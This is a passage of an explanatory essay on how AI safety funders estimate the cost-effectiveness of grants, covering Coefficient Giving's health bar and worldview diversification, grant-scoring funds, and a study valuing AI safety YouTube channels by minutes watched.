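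The adviser example makes the method look good because the guess is off by only a factor of two. If only 1 team in 2,000 were useful, the right answer would be 0.2 percent, and the calculated 17 percent would be almost 90 times too high. The intuitive 80 percent would be even further off, so this case doesn't favor intuition, but a funder who approved the grant because of the 17 percent would still be making a bad mistake.

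Estimates also take time, and funders may ignore them. When Sempere published his thresholds in 2026, he wrote that he no longer thought such work was worth the effort, given the idiosyncrasies of funding institutions.

### Coefficient Giving's bar

Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, has a numerical bar for global health grants, which it explains in *Cost-Effectiveness*. One unit of benefit is the value of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Coefficient Giving assumes that a 1 percent raise is equally valuable at any income, so $1 for someone who earns $500 a year counts as 100 units. A year of healthy life counts as 100,000 units. The bar is about 2,000 units per dollar, or a year of healthy life for every $50. A grant with a 10 percent chance of producing 30,000 units per dollar would also meet it.

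One example is the estimate for a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. Regulators would have to validate the scanner, use it and then get manufacturers to remove the lead. Coefficient Giving multiplied its guesses about these steps and expected the project to reduce the global burden of lead by 0.16 percent. That is about 23,000 years of healthy life for $350,000, or roughly 6,500 units per dollar. Coefficient Giving considered this strong enough to make the grant.

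Coefficient Giving has published no comparable figure for its AI grants. It says that similar principles guide all its work, but that it may skip the full calculation when a grant is hard to model. It also warns that models can undervalue basic research and policy change, and it never bases a grant on the numbers alone.

In its 2026 update on AI and biosecurity, Coefficient Giving mentions grants "clearly above our bar" without quantifying the bar. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organization for alignment research. It also approved, 12 days after the first conversation, $10 million for an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The update includes no calculation for either grant. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) mentions that staff are sharing AI tools for cost-effectiveness calculations, but not whether the AI safety teams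 use them. Staff may well make private estimates, but no published document shows that an estimate decided these grants.

A funder can apply the health bar of $50 per year of life to AI. If 8 billion people have an average of 40 years left to live, reducing existential risk by one basis point saves an expected 32 million years of life, so a funder could pay up to $1.6 billion for it. Zhang's range of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point is below that limit, even without counting future people.

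### Dividing money among worldviews

If 10¹⁴ future lives count, AI safety can look 500,000 times as good as malaria nets, and a donor who took that estimate literally would give nothing to nets. Coefficient Giving avoids this by dividing money among worldviews, which are sets of assumptions about what matters and how change happens. Its four worldviews focus on global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals. A very large estimate can affect which catastrophic-risk projects get funded, but it can't shift the whole budget to them.

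Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* mainly argues that there may be no common scale for comparing worldviews. Someone who thinks animal suffering matters will rank causes very differently from someone who doesn't, and more data won't settle their disagreement. Coefficient Giving therefore divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall. It has no precise formula for this and accepts that the result won't be the best by any single standard.

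It also presents the case against dividing money among worldviews. With perfect information, a funder might find that one worldview offers far better opportunities than the others and should get all the money. One reason investors diversify is to avoid bankruptcy, and philanthropists face no equivalent risk.

Diminishing returns are another reason to divide the money, but they justify a large share for each cause only if the causes are fairly close in value. Suppose returns to nets and AI safety are logarithmic. If safety is nine times as good at equal spending, the best split gives nets 10 percent. If safety is 500,000 times as good, nets should get about $2,000 out of $1 billion. The case for giving nets much more depends on the claim that worldviews can't be compared, which Coefficient Giving admits is controversial.

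That claim also conflicts with its stated aim of moving money between causes until the last dollar does equal good in each, because comparing causes requires a common scale. The CEO's letter describes a more modest practice of equalizing returns within causes and "sometimes" across them.

### Scores and rankings

The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialized in small early grants, relied on scores. In 2023, the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* explained that one manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved a grant if its average score exceeded a threshold, then 2.9. Managers mostly tried to judge whether a grant would pass, not to track its explicit expected cost-effectiveness, so a score of 4 didn't mean that a grant was twice as good as one with a score of 2.

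The fund had reason to work quickly because longer reviews would have been expensive. Between March 2022 and March 2023, it received 878 applications and approved 263, worth about $9.1 million. If analysts cost $110,000 a year, spending a week on each application would have cost about $1.9 million, a fifth of the money the fund gave away. Sempere reports that managers spent around an hour per grant.

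The fund is now closing because its managers want to do other work, though some will continue at a similar fund. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes the same scale, with a threshold of 2.5 to 3. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund also worries about "safety-washing", in which safety work makes dangerous AI look acceptable.

The Long-Term Future Fund will distribute much of its remaining money through a platform called Lightcone Commons, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Evaluators on the platform rank projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. The platform expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Nobody has to estimate how many basis points of existential risk a project would remove, but a ranking doesn't show whether the first project is 10 percent or 10 times better than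 the second. Ranking doesn't remove bias either, and one reader expected many recipients to be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

### Private estimates at Longview

Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, uses cost-effectiveness estimates, according to an employee's answer in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* It doesn't publish the reports on its private funds. Its *Frontier AI Fund* gave $11.1 million to 18 organizations between December 2024 and September 2025, and Longview offers the fund's report to people considering donating more than $100,000. Keeping reports private lets Longview support riskier or confidential projects, according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

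Outsiders have sometimes seen more of a funder's reasoning than the public has. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, assessed Longview's public fund on behalf of Giving What We Can, with access to the private reasoning behind some grants. The evaluation gives small donors some assurance, though they still can't check the estimates themselves. Longview is now closing the fund, which had more than 2,000 donors.

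### Counting minutes of video

Funders can avoid estimating existential risk by measuring earlier results, such as research papers or trained researchers. MATS, for example, reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety. But it accepts only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, so many alumni might have found such jobs anyway. Sempere suggests comparing people who barely got into a program with people who barely missed. If 80 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second ended up working in AI safety, the program's effect would be about 30 percentage points.

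The most detailed public example measures viewing time. Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, compared channels that explain the dangers of AI. Marcus Abramovitch recommends grants for Manifund, where Austin Chen works. They wanted to begin a "GiveWell for AI safety", and chose videos because the data were easiest to get. Their formula is

quality-adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

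The audience weight is 1 for a random person and higher for someone more influential. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important message. The average video by Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber, is set at 1. The message weight runs from −1 to 1, depending on how much the person making the estimate agrees with the message. Dividing the total by the cost, which includes the value of unpaid work and subtracts revenue, gives minutes per dollar.

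Abramovitch and Austin found that good channels produce about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. A dollar spent promoting a video on YouTube buys about 8 unadjusted minutes. A dollar spent on a Super Bowl advertisement also buys about 8, or 24 if the mostly American audience gets a weight of 3.

The weights strongly affect the results. The first estimate for Miles was 31.6 million minutes of viewing for about $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar. An audience weight of 12 raises this to about 380. Abramovitch asked around 50 people about AI safety video makers and chose such a high weight because everyone named Miles first and three said they worked in the field because of him. Michaël Trazzi, who runs two of the other channels, replied that people remember Miles because he was the earliest.

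Trazzi also found that the study had underestimated viewing of his TikTok videos by about a factor of ten. He counted $8,000 in costs instead of $24,000 and got 389 adjusted minutes per dollar, compared with the published 18. Abramovitch replied that the cost should be $26,000, because Trazzi had also worked for weeks without pay. Using Trazzi's viewing data and Abramovitch's cost gives about 120. Trazzi then proposed raising the quality weight from 0.1 to 1, which would multiply any of these results by ten. The exchange supports publishing estimates, since Trazzi could correct the data, but it also shows that two informed people can still disagree widely.

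Other readers questioned using minutes as the unit. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour, though the second produces 20 percent more minutes. Michael Dickens thought a viewer's hundredth minute probably matters far less than the first, and ranked the channels by views per dollar. He also combined views and minutes by taking the geometric mean of each channel's results relative to the average. Neither measure adjusts for quality, and both use the original data.

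| Channel | Views per dollar | Views and minutes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi (TikTok) | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| AI Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |

The TikTok channel is far ahead on views but behind two of the others on the combined measure. Abramovitch defended counting minutes by asking when anyone had ever taken action because of a video under a minute long. Drew Spartz, who makes AI Species, added that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less per view for short videos.

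80,000 Hours, which makes the AI in Context videos, estimated that an hour spent watching them is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. That range spans a factor of 100, but even at the low end, 80,000 Hours considered the videos' cost reasonable compared with its other programs.

This comparison doesn't convert minutes into existential risk. At 200 adjusted minutes per dollar, videos would match a price of $100 million per basis point only if 20 billion adjusted minutes removed one basis point of risk. Nobody has evidence that they would, and some viewers might respond by investing in AI. The comparison can help a funder choose between channels, but not between videos and technical research.

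Abramovitch said that the results shouldn't cause large shifts in funding. Mox used a figure of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar to promote a fellowship it planned for video makers, but this doesn't show that the figure decided a grant.

### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

Dickens thinks nobody could come close to GiveWell's rigor in estimating how much an AI safety charity reduces extinction risk. People would disagree about the inputs, and changing them would radically change the results. He still thinks rough estimates are underrated.

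Claire Zabel, who had moved from GiveWell to Open Philanthropy, added that AI changes too quickly for such estimates. A study that GiveWell relies on took about eight years from start to publication, while an AI research method can go out of fashion within a few years. She also thought fewer donors would respond to the estimates, which makes them less valuable to produce.

Chen pointed out that the field is small and that people learn about projects by word of mouth. Few people have the skill to evaluate grants well, and they would have to cope with the reaction if they published criticism of people they know. These social reasons help explain the lack of published estimates. Uncertainty alone doesn't explain it, because an evaluator could publish a wide range or, as the researcher Neel Nanda suggested, estimate what an extra million dollars would achieve under stated assumptions.

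The funds themselves have also been hard to evaluate. In 2026, Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reported that both funds the organization relied on for catastrophic risks were closing. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements, but only one, a nuclear weapons fund, was ready for evaluation. The organization plans to assess more funds in early 2027, including the Transformative AI Fund, which is replacing the Long-Term Future Fund.

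### What new money does to the next dollar

Employees of AI companies may soon give away large sums. EA Funds, which runs the Transformative AI Fund, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending. Ransohoff expects much of the early money to fund efforts to make the transition to advanced AI go well.

If funders choose the best projects first, each additional dollar does less good. The Long-Term Future Fund illustrated this in 2023 with fictional but representative grants. With about $1 million to spend over six months, it might help a physics PhD student move into AI safety. With $10 million, it might also pay for a student to present a paper that its managers didn't consider particularly impactful. If each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk, then after total spending grows fivefold,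 reducing risk by another basis point costs five times as much.

But a donation made before the new money arrives could be worth more than one made afterward. EA Funds argues that the field lacks organizations able to use billions of dollars, and that a first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a project starts. EA Funds has an interest in this argument because it is asking for donations. But Coefficient Giving also thinks money given today is worth more than money given in two years, because organizations need time to hire and plan.

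Staff time also limits funders. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, hiring one fewer grantmaker usually means millions of dollars sit in an account for another year. If a large funder would have paid for a project anyway, a small donor's $10,000 just frees $10,000 of the funder's money, which may then sit unused. The small donor does more good by finding a project that the large funder has no time to investigate.

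The health benchmark can also change. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. If the larger commitment funds the cheapest remaining ways to save lives, and saving the next life costs $10,000, the break-even price for AI safety rises from $4 billion to $8 billion per basis point.

### Checking an estimate

A reader can test an estimate, such as Sempere's model of the AI safety community, without building another one. That model implies a cost of about $7 million per basis point of existential risk reduced.

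Sempere's figure is an average for past work, so it probably understates the price of the next basis point after several years of rapid growth.

The input that most affects the result is the one with the largest ratio between the top and bottom of its range. In this model, the amount of risk removed varies by a factor of 200 and the number of people by a factor of 33, while pay and years of work each vary by little more than a factor of 2, so better salary data would hardly narrow the result. This test misses inputs given as single numbers, such as the student's 5 percent for each doubling of research, so it also helps to check which of those are guesses.

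Sempere left out harm because he considered technical safety research relatively harmless, though he worried that the community had drawn attention to how powerful AI could become. If there is a 30 percent chance that the community raised the risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it, the expected reduction falls by 60 percent and the price rises to about $17.5 million. At 50 percent, the expected reduction is zero.

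The last check is to ask how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the decision. For a donor who counts only present lives, safety work at $7 million per basis point beats nets unless that price is more than about 570 times too low. But if another safety project costs $10 million per basis point, an error of less than 50 percent could reverse the choice between them. The reader should also ask what evidence would change the estimate that much. For a training program, that evidence could be the careers of applicants who barely missed a place. If they do as much safety research as the people who got in, the program's estimated effect should fall close to zero.
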